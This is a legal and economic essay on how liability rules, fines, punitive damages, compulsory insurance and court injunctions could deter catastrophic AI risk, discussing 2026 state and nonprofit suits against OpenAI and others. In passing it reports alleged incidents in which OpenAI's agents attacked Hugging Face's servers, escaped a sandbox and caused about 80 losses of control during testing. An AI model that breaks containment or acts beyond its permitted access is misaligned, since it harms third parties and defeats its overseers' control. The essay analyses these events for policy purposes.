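Strict liability normally gives companies a stronger reason to take care than negligence does. Ramakrishnan argues that the reverse can be true when a disaster would bankrupt the company. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable option and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it may as well choose the more profitable option. Under negligence, it has a reason to choose the less damaging one, because it might then convince a jury that it took reasonable care and keep its assets.

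In another of his examples, a company with $5 billion of assets faces a 2% risk of doing $200 billion of damage. It can buy basic, advanced or comprehensive safety measures. The table shows the total cost of each choice, calculated from his figures. It assumes that victims always sue and that a company that meets the negligence standard pays no damages. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Measures | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Company's expected cost, strict liability | Company's expected cost, negligence (advanced measures required) |
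|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the company does best with the basic ones. A negligence rule gives a better result if the court requires the advanced measures, because the company then saves money by adopting them.

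But if the court required the comprehensive measures, the company would go back to the basic ones and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Its expected loss without any precautions is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, and no rule about damages can give it a financial reason to spend more than that. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures as well, but on his own figures that incentive is too weak.

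### The penalties on the books

Officials can fine a company before anyone is hurt, so a fine can be smaller than the potential harm and still deter the company. It only has to exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule, divided by the chance of being caught. If a company would save $500 million by skipping a safety test and has a 50% chance of being caught, a fine above $1 billion is enough.

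Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of scale. Khaleej Times reports $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Roughly how long Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 1 second |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
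| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days of that year's revenue |

A $1 million penalty may be enough to make a company file a report that costs $50,000 to prepare, but it will not persuade a company to delay a release worth hundreds of millions. The European fine is much more serious. At the end of October, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $81 billion, and 3% of that would be about $2.4 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

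The American totals depend heavily on how a court counts violations. In a case about pelvic implants, a California judge found about 275,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson, mostly in its marketing materials. The judge's penalty of $1,250 for each violation came to $344 million, which an appeal court reduced to $302 million in 2022. Copyright law sets damages for each work copied, and in 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books.

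In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would owe at most $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law if the court counted the whole attack as one violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted, and $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents that joined the attack. If the state could prove that OpenAI had misled a million Californians about safety, and the court counted each of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The judge would still have to consider the seriousness of the conduct and the company's wealth, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

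Counting violations this way works better for mass deception than for catastrophe. A misleading advertisement can produce a million violations, while a decision to run a dangerous test may produce only one, even if it puts millions of people at risk.

A small fine can still hurt a company's reputation. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that reputational damage from litigation deterred companies more than the money they had to pay. That effect depends on customers and investors caring about the violation, and they may not care much about a late report or a missing test.

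### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants courts to make developers pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. His 2024 proposal, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, relies on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, usually to punish very bad conduct. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in disaster, the developer would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages based on the size and likelihood of the disaster.

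In the invented example, the company expects to pay $0.5 billion a year towards an expected loss of $10 billion, which leaves $9.5 billion uncovered. Suppose the same carelessness causes a small accident, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers, once every five years on average. Punitive damages of $47.5 billion for each accident would make up the difference, since $47.5 billion × 1/5 is $9.5 billion. The company would then have a reason to reduce the danger long before the disaster, and the proposal would work even if the disaster left nobody to sue.

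However, the small accidents have to be fairly common. If they happened only once in 20 years, each award would have to be $190 billion, which the company could not pay with assets of $100 billion. It could pay only if the accidents happened more often than about once in ten years. The accidents must also have the same causes as the disaster. Otherwise, a developer could prevent them and leave the larger danger untouched. Weil would adjust the award according to how closely the two risks are connected.

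American law restricts punitive damages in several ways. California, for example, allows them only if the plaintiff presents clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A developer that underestimated a risk may not have acted with any of these. State legislatures could remove this requirement, and Weil wants them to.

The federal Constitution is harder to change. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145 million in a case with $1 million of compensation. It held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the break-in in the example did $10 million of damage, a punitive award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, while an award of $47.5 billion would be 4,750 times the compensation.

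Some precedent supports Weil. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, and several justices took into account the much greater harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But that harm would have fallen mainly on the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. An AI catastrophe would mostly injure people who were not parties to a lawsuit over an earlier break-in.

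A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1% and another at 0.01%, the award in the example would vary about a hundredfold. Developers facing such awards would have a strong incentive to hide near misses or settle them quietly, so regulators would lose the warnings they most need.

Weil also supports strict liability for frontier AI, because he thinks a negligence claim fails if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find it careless to release a model at all if the remaining danger was too great. He also doubts that courts would treat AI development as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the category that attracts strict liability, since they usually reserve it for uncommon activities such as storing explosives in a city. The case for including AI development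 weakens as more companies build dangerous models.

### Compulsory insurance

A government can also require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer charges for a risk every year, so a developer would pay for a dangerous practice before it led to a disaster or a lawsuit. If the insurer reduced the premium for better safeguards, the developer would save money by adopting them.

Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Insurers can make a client pay part of each claim, inspect its practices, refuse to cover dangerous conduct or pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for an AI insurance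 company but says it did not fund the research.

Insurers could correct several distortions that lead AI developers to take too little care. The best known is that a developer may be judgment-proof, or unable to pay the full damages. Developers may also race each other to market, expect a government bailout or be too optimistic about their own products. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to make a more sober estimate of the risks. Developers also have less reason to fund safety research because the results may help their competitors. An insurer that covered all the major developers would benefit no matter which of them used the results.

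Trout expects insurers to add much less when a product has small, frequent faults, because customers already avoid companies that sell bad products. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent harm they will never have to pay for, including damage above the policy's limit and damage that victims cannot prove. If the company in the invented example had to insure the full $1 trillion, the fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, would be 1% × 50% × $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year. That is ten times the company's expected payment without insurance, but only half the expected loss, because half the victims' claims would fail.

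Insurers do not always use their influence. Critics cited by Trout describe insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information instead of reducing danger. Trout therefore rejects a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance. He would prefer a requirement that covered only catastrophic risks and led the major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. A single insurer would not have to lower its standards to compete.

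Trout would not let a developer satisfy the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer alone owns. A captive adds no outside money or independent judgement. OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The company reportedly had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay for 0.03% of the damage in the invented example.

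### What insurers will not cover

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares, Anthropic warned investors that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes this passage and another warning that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

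The warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because it is worded with "may" rather than "will", and companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The list in this filing runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The point about insurers' capacity is easier to verify. American property and casualty insurers together had a little over $1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, and they also need it for hurricanes, fires and car accidents.

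Insurers have been excluding AI-related harm from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in insurers' filings with 49 states by mid-2026. All were for commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries and property damage. This is a count of filings, so it does not show how many customers have lost coverage. Older policies that don't mention AI may still cover harm it causes.

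Specialised AI insurance policies fill only some of the gap. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so they might not pay if an agent did something else. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

The insurance market may improve. National Law Review compares AI with cyber risk, which insurers at first covered by accident, then excluded, and eventually insured through separate policies. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes large insurers testing policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Such losses are fairly easy to measure and usually have an identifiable victim. Insurers can learn from experience how to price them, but they can't do this for a disaster that has never happened.

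### The example of nuclear power

Nuclear power companies in the 1950s also risked causing more damage than they could pay for. American insurers would cover each reactor for only $60 million, while a 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. Manufacturers did not want to risk bankruptcy, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that year. It added up to $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of that estimate.

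Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever was at fault, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, but the law commits Congress to consider further compensation. After a serious release of radiation, companies give up some of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the limit.

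The same approach to AI would make compensation more certain but might weaken deterrence. Suppose that in the invented example, six developers each agreed to contribute up to $20 billion after a disaster, regardless of fault. Victims could count on $120 billion, instead of the even chance of $100 billion they would have under ordinary law. But the company responsible would expect to pay only $200 million a year (1% of $20 billion), compared with $500 million under ordinary law.

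The other five developers would together face an expected cost of $1 billion a year from that company's carelessness, so they would have a good reason to watch it. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators similarly set up an institute that inspects and rates plants, and their jointly owned insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. To do the same, AI developers would have to let inspectors acting for their competitors see some of their most valuable secrets. Nuclear operators also need a federal licence, so American nuclear safety has never depended on the cost of an accident alone.

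Removing the cap on liability would not solve the problem either. Japanese law puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but before the 2011 Fukushima disaster it required the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, to have only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion. The company could not pay that on its own, so the government financed the payments and took majority control of the company in 2012.

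Tran points out that a state often has to act as the insurer of last resort for risks of this size, but finds this harder to justify for AI than for vaccines or nuclear energy, because much of AI's benefit may go to private companies. A government that promised to pay for AI disasters would give developers another reason to take risks, unless it charged them for the promise.

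## Asking a court to halt or change AI development

A company can choose to pay damages and insurance premiums and continue its dangerous conduct. An injunction removes that choice, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court, usually with fines. A court can also issue an injunction before anyone is hurt, which could in principle prevent a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

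### Getting an order before trial

A court grants a permanent injunction only after the plaintiff wins, which can take years. Anyone who wants to stop a training run needs an order sooner. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order at very short notice, for a few days or weeks, and then a preliminary injunction that lasts until judgment. (Florida's courts call a preliminary injunction a temporary injunction.) In Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), lawyers for an anonymous plaintiff asked a San Francisco judge to issue both orders against OpenAI.

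Before granting a preliminary injunction, a federal judge must find that the plaintiff will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardship favours the plaintiff, and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida courts apply much the same test. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court ruled that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and that the Navy's need for realistic training would have outweighed the harm anyway. AI developers could make a similar argument about competition with China, which is also the Trump administration's main reason for avoiding large-scale regulation.

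California's state courts weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided. Governments face an easier test. If a statute authorises an injunction and officials show that they will probably win, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the company. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm.

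Such cases can move quickly, but the resulting orders may never take effect. In May 2020 California and three of its cities sued Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as independent contractors. In August a judge ordered the companies to stop, and in October an appeal court upheld the order. It never took effect, because the appeal court had suspended it during the appeal and in November voters approved a measure, paid for largely by the companies, that changed the law.

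Private plaintiffs in California, unlike government bodies, normally have to provide a financial guarantee to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been a mistake. A guarantee large enough to cover a freeze on a leading AI company could be billions of dollars, far more than a charity could raise.

Richard Posner, an American judge and economist, expressed the balancing exercise as a formula in a 1986 case. Let *w* be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *L* the harm that an order would prevent before then, and *D* the defendant's loss from the order. The judge should grant the order if

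*w* × *L* > (1 − *w*) × *D*

Suppose a two-year freeze would cost a developer $40 billion and the plaintiff has a 25% chance of winning. The right-hand side is 75% of $40 billion, or $30 billion, so the freeze would have to prevent more than $120 billion of expected harm. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the freeze would have to reduce its probability over those two years by more than 12 percentage points. For a $10 trillion disaster, a reduction of just over 1.2 points would be enough. Few judges do this calculation, and they have no reliable estimate of its most important input, the probability of disaster.

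### Nuisance and unfair competition

A plaintiff also needs a law that the company is breaking or about to break. No American statute forbids training a dangerous model, so plaintiffs in 2026 have relied mainly on older, general laws.

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Traditional examples include blocking a road and fouling a river. In California, the interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. Judges decide whether it is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the activity. Officials can sue to have the nuisance ended, or "abated", without showing that the defendant intended harm.

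Judges can sometimes stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order closing a chemical waste site in the village of Wilsonville and requiring its owner to dig up the waste, even though the state's environmental agency had issued permits for the site. The site lay partly above an abandoned coal mine, and experts had testified that the ground could sink, letting chemicals escape or react explosively. The court held that the village needed to show only that substantial injury was highly probable.

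California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law, including the law of nuisance. A judge can also stop a company that "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so a plaintiff may be able to sue before the company carries out its plan. The law is better suited to changing conduct than to punishing it, since its penalties are only $2,500 per violation.

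### The suits of 2026

Between June and November, ten states and four nonprofit groups asked courts to control how companies develop or sell AI. No court has tested their factual claims at trial.

| Suit | Filed | Main legal claims | Order sought on AI development | Latest reported position, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman | 1 June; motion on 28 September | Deceptive trade, negligence, defective product, public nuisance | No new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party | Motion pending |
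| Eight states against OpenAI | 14 October | Deceptive safety claims, misuse of children's data | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Pending in eight courts |
| Four nonprofits against five developers | 12 November | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | No development or release of new frontier models | No response filed |
| California against OpenAI | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to the way OpenAI develops and tests models | No ruling |

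Florida began with a consumer case. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of selling ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage violence, self-harm and addiction. The state makes ten claims and asks the court to award damages, impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, permanently end the practices and hold Altman personally liable. None of its requests in June concerned the development of new models.

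In July, Florida and OpenAI were disputing which court should hear the case. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and called OpenAI's arguments for a federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). By late September the case was back in state court in Highlands County, where Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a much more ambitious motion.

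*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) describes Florida's motion for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state also wanted to keep minors off ChatGPT and to prevent the chatbot from prolonging conversations or imitating a person. It cited the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. Its lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported restraint and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast."

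OpenAI has not accepted that invitation. Its spokesman said it would work with Florida on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). He also said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

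The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states shared lawyers and that long passages of their complaints were identical, although each state filed in its own courts. The states mostly accuse OpenAI of presenting harmful products as safe, especially to parents. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

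The nonprofits' suit is the broadest. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that the companies do not fully understand their own "black boxes" and have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. No defendant had filed a response by the day after the suit began.

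California's suit focuses on how OpenAI runs its experiments. The California Attorney General alleges that the company deliberately removes safeguards from its models during testing, and that it failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about how closely it watched its agents. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants an injunction and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

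OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out is a weak defence, because a driver cannot escape a speeding fine by pointing to other speeding cars. But the objection is stronger when a judge decides what to order, since stopping one company may simply help its rivals. The nonprofits can answer it because they sued five companies at once.

### Who may sue, and over what danger

Attorneys general can sue to protect the public without having suffered any loss, but the nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they want to stop. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News.

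California law gives the nonprofits a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy it considered harmful. Time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count. But each nonprofit will have to link its spending to the defendants' conduct, and a court might more readily link that spending to existing chatbots than to a superintelligence nobody has built.

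All the plaintiffs then have to prove that harm is coming. Statements by the companies' leaders can help, because a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it in court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. However, his estimate concerns the whole industry over an unspecified period, so a judge can't tell from it how likely the next training run is to cause a disaster, or how much an order would reduce that likelihood.

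California can rely on events that have already happened. According to CBS News, Rob Bonta argues that the incidents will grow in scope and frequency without better safeguards. More than 80 admitted losses of control are good evidence that there will be another, but weaker evidence that there will be a catastrophe. Florida's motion also cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

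At Wilsonville, experts could examine the ground, the mine and the chemicals and explain how an accident would happen. An AI expert can similarly explain how capable agents, a leaky network and a slow response to alerts could lead to another break-in. For human extinction, the expert would have to rely on forecasts about models that do not exist yet. A judge could therefore find another break-in highly probable and still think a general freeze unjustified.

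OpenAI may also argue that the danger has passed because it has paused training and improved its security. Judges tend to be suspicious of this argument because a company that stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over. But such improvements make an urgent order harder to justify.

### The precedent of the opioid cases

Thousands of American state and local governments used nuisance law to sue companies that made or sold opioid painkillers. The results in court were mixed, and appeals courts overturned some of their largest victories.

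In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards ending the state's opioid crisis. The state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment two years later. It held that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and sale of a lawful product, partly because the company could not control the drugs after selling them. In 2022 a federal judge in Ohio ordered three pharmacy chains to pay two counties $650 million. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred such nuisance claims.

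A group of California counties and the city of Oakland lost at trial in 2021. The judge found that they had not shown how much of the rise in prescriptions came from misleading marketing rather than from appropriate decisions by doctors. But not every ruling has gone against local governments. In 2025 a federal appeals court revived a West Virginia city and county's claim against three drug distributors after a trial judge had rejected it.

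Florida's nuisance claim is open to the Oklahoma objection because it mainly concerns the marketing and sale of ChatGPT. California's claim is less open to it because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI had not sold them to anyone. It could have switched them off at any time if it had known what they were doing. But breaking into one company's servers looks more like a wrong against that company than an interference with a public right, so California has to persuade the court that careless testing threatens everyone who depends on the internet.

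California's courts have interpreted nuisance fairly broadly. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. They had to pay to remove the danger from older houses. But the case began in 2000 and didn't end until 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million.

The opioid suits achieved much more through settlements than through judgments. Companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in total, and three large distributors agreed to pool their data so that an independent monitor could watch for suspicious orders. Some companies also changed their practices while the suits were pending. In February 2018, after selling OxyContin for more than 20 years, Purdue Pharma said it would stop promoting opioids to doctors.

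A pending suit could have a similar effect on an AI company, which may prefer to add safeguards before a judge chooses them. OpenAI's training pause is poor evidence of this. The company announced the pause by 25 September, three days before Florida filed its motion, and an escape from another sandbox on 20 September is a more obvious cause.

### Wording an order that a judge can enforce

An injunction must be specific enough for a company to know what it may not do, because a judge cannot fairly punish the company for disobeying a vague instruction. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data security programme. The order did not require or forbid any specific act, so a judge enforcing it would have had to decide case by case what LabMD had to do.

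The eight states want an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to establish that a model has the right values, and there is no agreed list of those values. The term "self-improving" is also unclear. California describes recursive self-improvement as models building the next generation of models. Engineers already use AI to write code, so a court would have to decide how much of the work a model could do before the ban applied.

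Florida's proposal avoids some of these difficulties by leaving the decision to someone else. It would require "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). The judge could easily check whether a third party had approved the guardrails. But the order would need to specify who could approve them and by what standard, or OpenAI could hire a lenient consultant.

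A court order about containment would be much easier to write, as a law would be, because an engineer can inspect a network. For example, a judge could forbid OpenAI to train or test models above a stated size on any network connected to the internet, and require it to pause a run if no one answered a serious alert within 15 minutes.

OpenAI could object even to this, arguing that judges are badly placed to make industrial policy. The Supreme Court was sympathetic to a similar objection in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), when states wanted a federal court to limit power companies' greenhouse gas emissions. It ruled that Congress had given that job to an expert agency, which had resources that judges lacked. No federal agency has been given the equivalent job for frontier AI, so OpenAI's argument would be weaker. OpenAI could also argue that California's legislature chose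 disclosure rules for frontier models in SB 53 and left companies free to train them, though the legislature did not rule out treating training as a nuisance.

### Monitors and long supervision

Judges can appoint an expert to inspect a company, often at the company's expense. They can also supervise the company for years under a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order.

The US government's antitrust case against Microsoft is an encouraging example. Under a 2002 decree, three technical experts got an office on Microsoft's campus, their own staff and access to the Windows source code. The judge relied on their reports and extended the supervision, which ended in 2011. A similar committee at OpenAI could read alerts, inspect networks and test the sandboxes by attacking them, and would learn far more than a judge could from lawyers' submissions.

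Supervision can also fail badly. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California energy company, was on criminal probation from 2017 to 2022 after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people. A federal monitor and an unusually active judge, William Alsup, supervised the company, but its equipment still started fires that killed more than 100 people during those five years. Alsup said at the end that the company remained "a continuing menace to California". His power to demand information and impose conditions did not enable him to quickly clear the trees around tens of thousands of miles of power lines.

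A company may also obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. In 2021 a federal judge ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Appeals delayed the order until January 2024. Apple then let developers link to other payment methods but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through those links. In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt, relying on internal documents that showed its executives' intent. The court enforced its order, but only after three and a half years, which is a long time in AI development.

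California can already hold OpenAI to some safety commitments without proving in its lawsuit that the company's conduct is a nuisance. In October 2025 Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional corporate structure, and the company accepted binding conditions in return. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can order it to halt a model's release, and directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety questions.

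The agreement still lets a committee of OpenAI's directors decide whether to halt a release. The power to halt releases would also have done little to prevent the July attack, which happened during a test. California's complaint relies on unfair competition and nuisance instead of a breach of the agreement.

### Orders from ten states

OpenAI now faces similar claims in the courts of ten states. Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts considering many of the same claims before California sued. Federal judges can bring related federal cases together, but no equivalent procedure exists for cases in the courts of different states.

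Bringing similar cases before several judges improves the plaintiffs' chances of getting some kind of order. If each of ten judges independently had a 10% chance of halting development, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The real figure would be lower because the cases share arguments and evidence, so a weakness in one is likely to be a weakness in others. The strictest of the ten judges could also decide how OpenAI trains models for the whole country, even if the other nine disagreed.

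Orders from different judges don't necessarily conflict. If one required third-party approval and another required a disconnected network, OpenAI could comply with both. The orders would conflict if, for example, one court told OpenAI to delete children's conversations and another told it to preserve them as evidence. Judges can usually resolve such problems by talking to each other, but the arguments would take time. Ten different injunctions would also strengthen President Trump's case for one national standard, "not 50 discordant state ones", a phrase that Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* quotes from his executive order.

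A state judge might also limit an order to the judge's own state. According to The Blaze, Florida's proposal would bar OpenAI from releasing new models in the state unless it met the terms, though existing models could remain. Such an order would be easier to defend than a ban on research in California. But Florida has only about 7% of the American population, and OpenAI could keep training models and selling them everywhere else.

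### Rivals, foreign developers and published weights

An injunction binds the companies in the case, their staff, and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. If Florida won everything it asked for, Anthropic and Google could continue. If the nonprofits won, five of the largest American developers would have to stop, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would not. An American judge could try to keep DeepSeek's products off the American market but could hardly supervise its training runs in Hangzhou.

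How much a court-ordered freeze on some companies would achieve depends partly on how far behind the others are. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, those whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If open developers kept up their pace during a two-year freeze, they would catch up with the frozen companies after about four months and move ahead of them for the remaining 20. They might well slow down, though, since some of them learn from the outputs of closed models and would have no new models to copy. Their progress also depends on their supply of chips.

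Outside competition reduces the value of a freeze in Posner's formula. If rivals carried on and the freeze removed only a quarter of the total risk, that risk would have to be four times as large to justify the freeze. In the earlier example, the probability over two years would have to exceed 48% for a $1 trillion disaster and 4.8% for a $10 trillion disaster.

A court can order a developer to stop distributing a model's weights, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded, so an injunction against publishing weights has to come before publication. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies continued to circulate. A judge usually has no way to identify the people who hold copies, who can train the model further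 to remove its safeguards.

A court's limited reach is much less of a problem for orders about containment. Disconnecting a training network might delay OpenAI, but probably not enough for a rival to overtake it. The order would also make break-ins by OpenAI's own agents less likely, whether or not DeepSeek disconnected its own network. But a freeze intended to prevent superintelligence would achieve little unless nearly everyone capable of building it also stopped.
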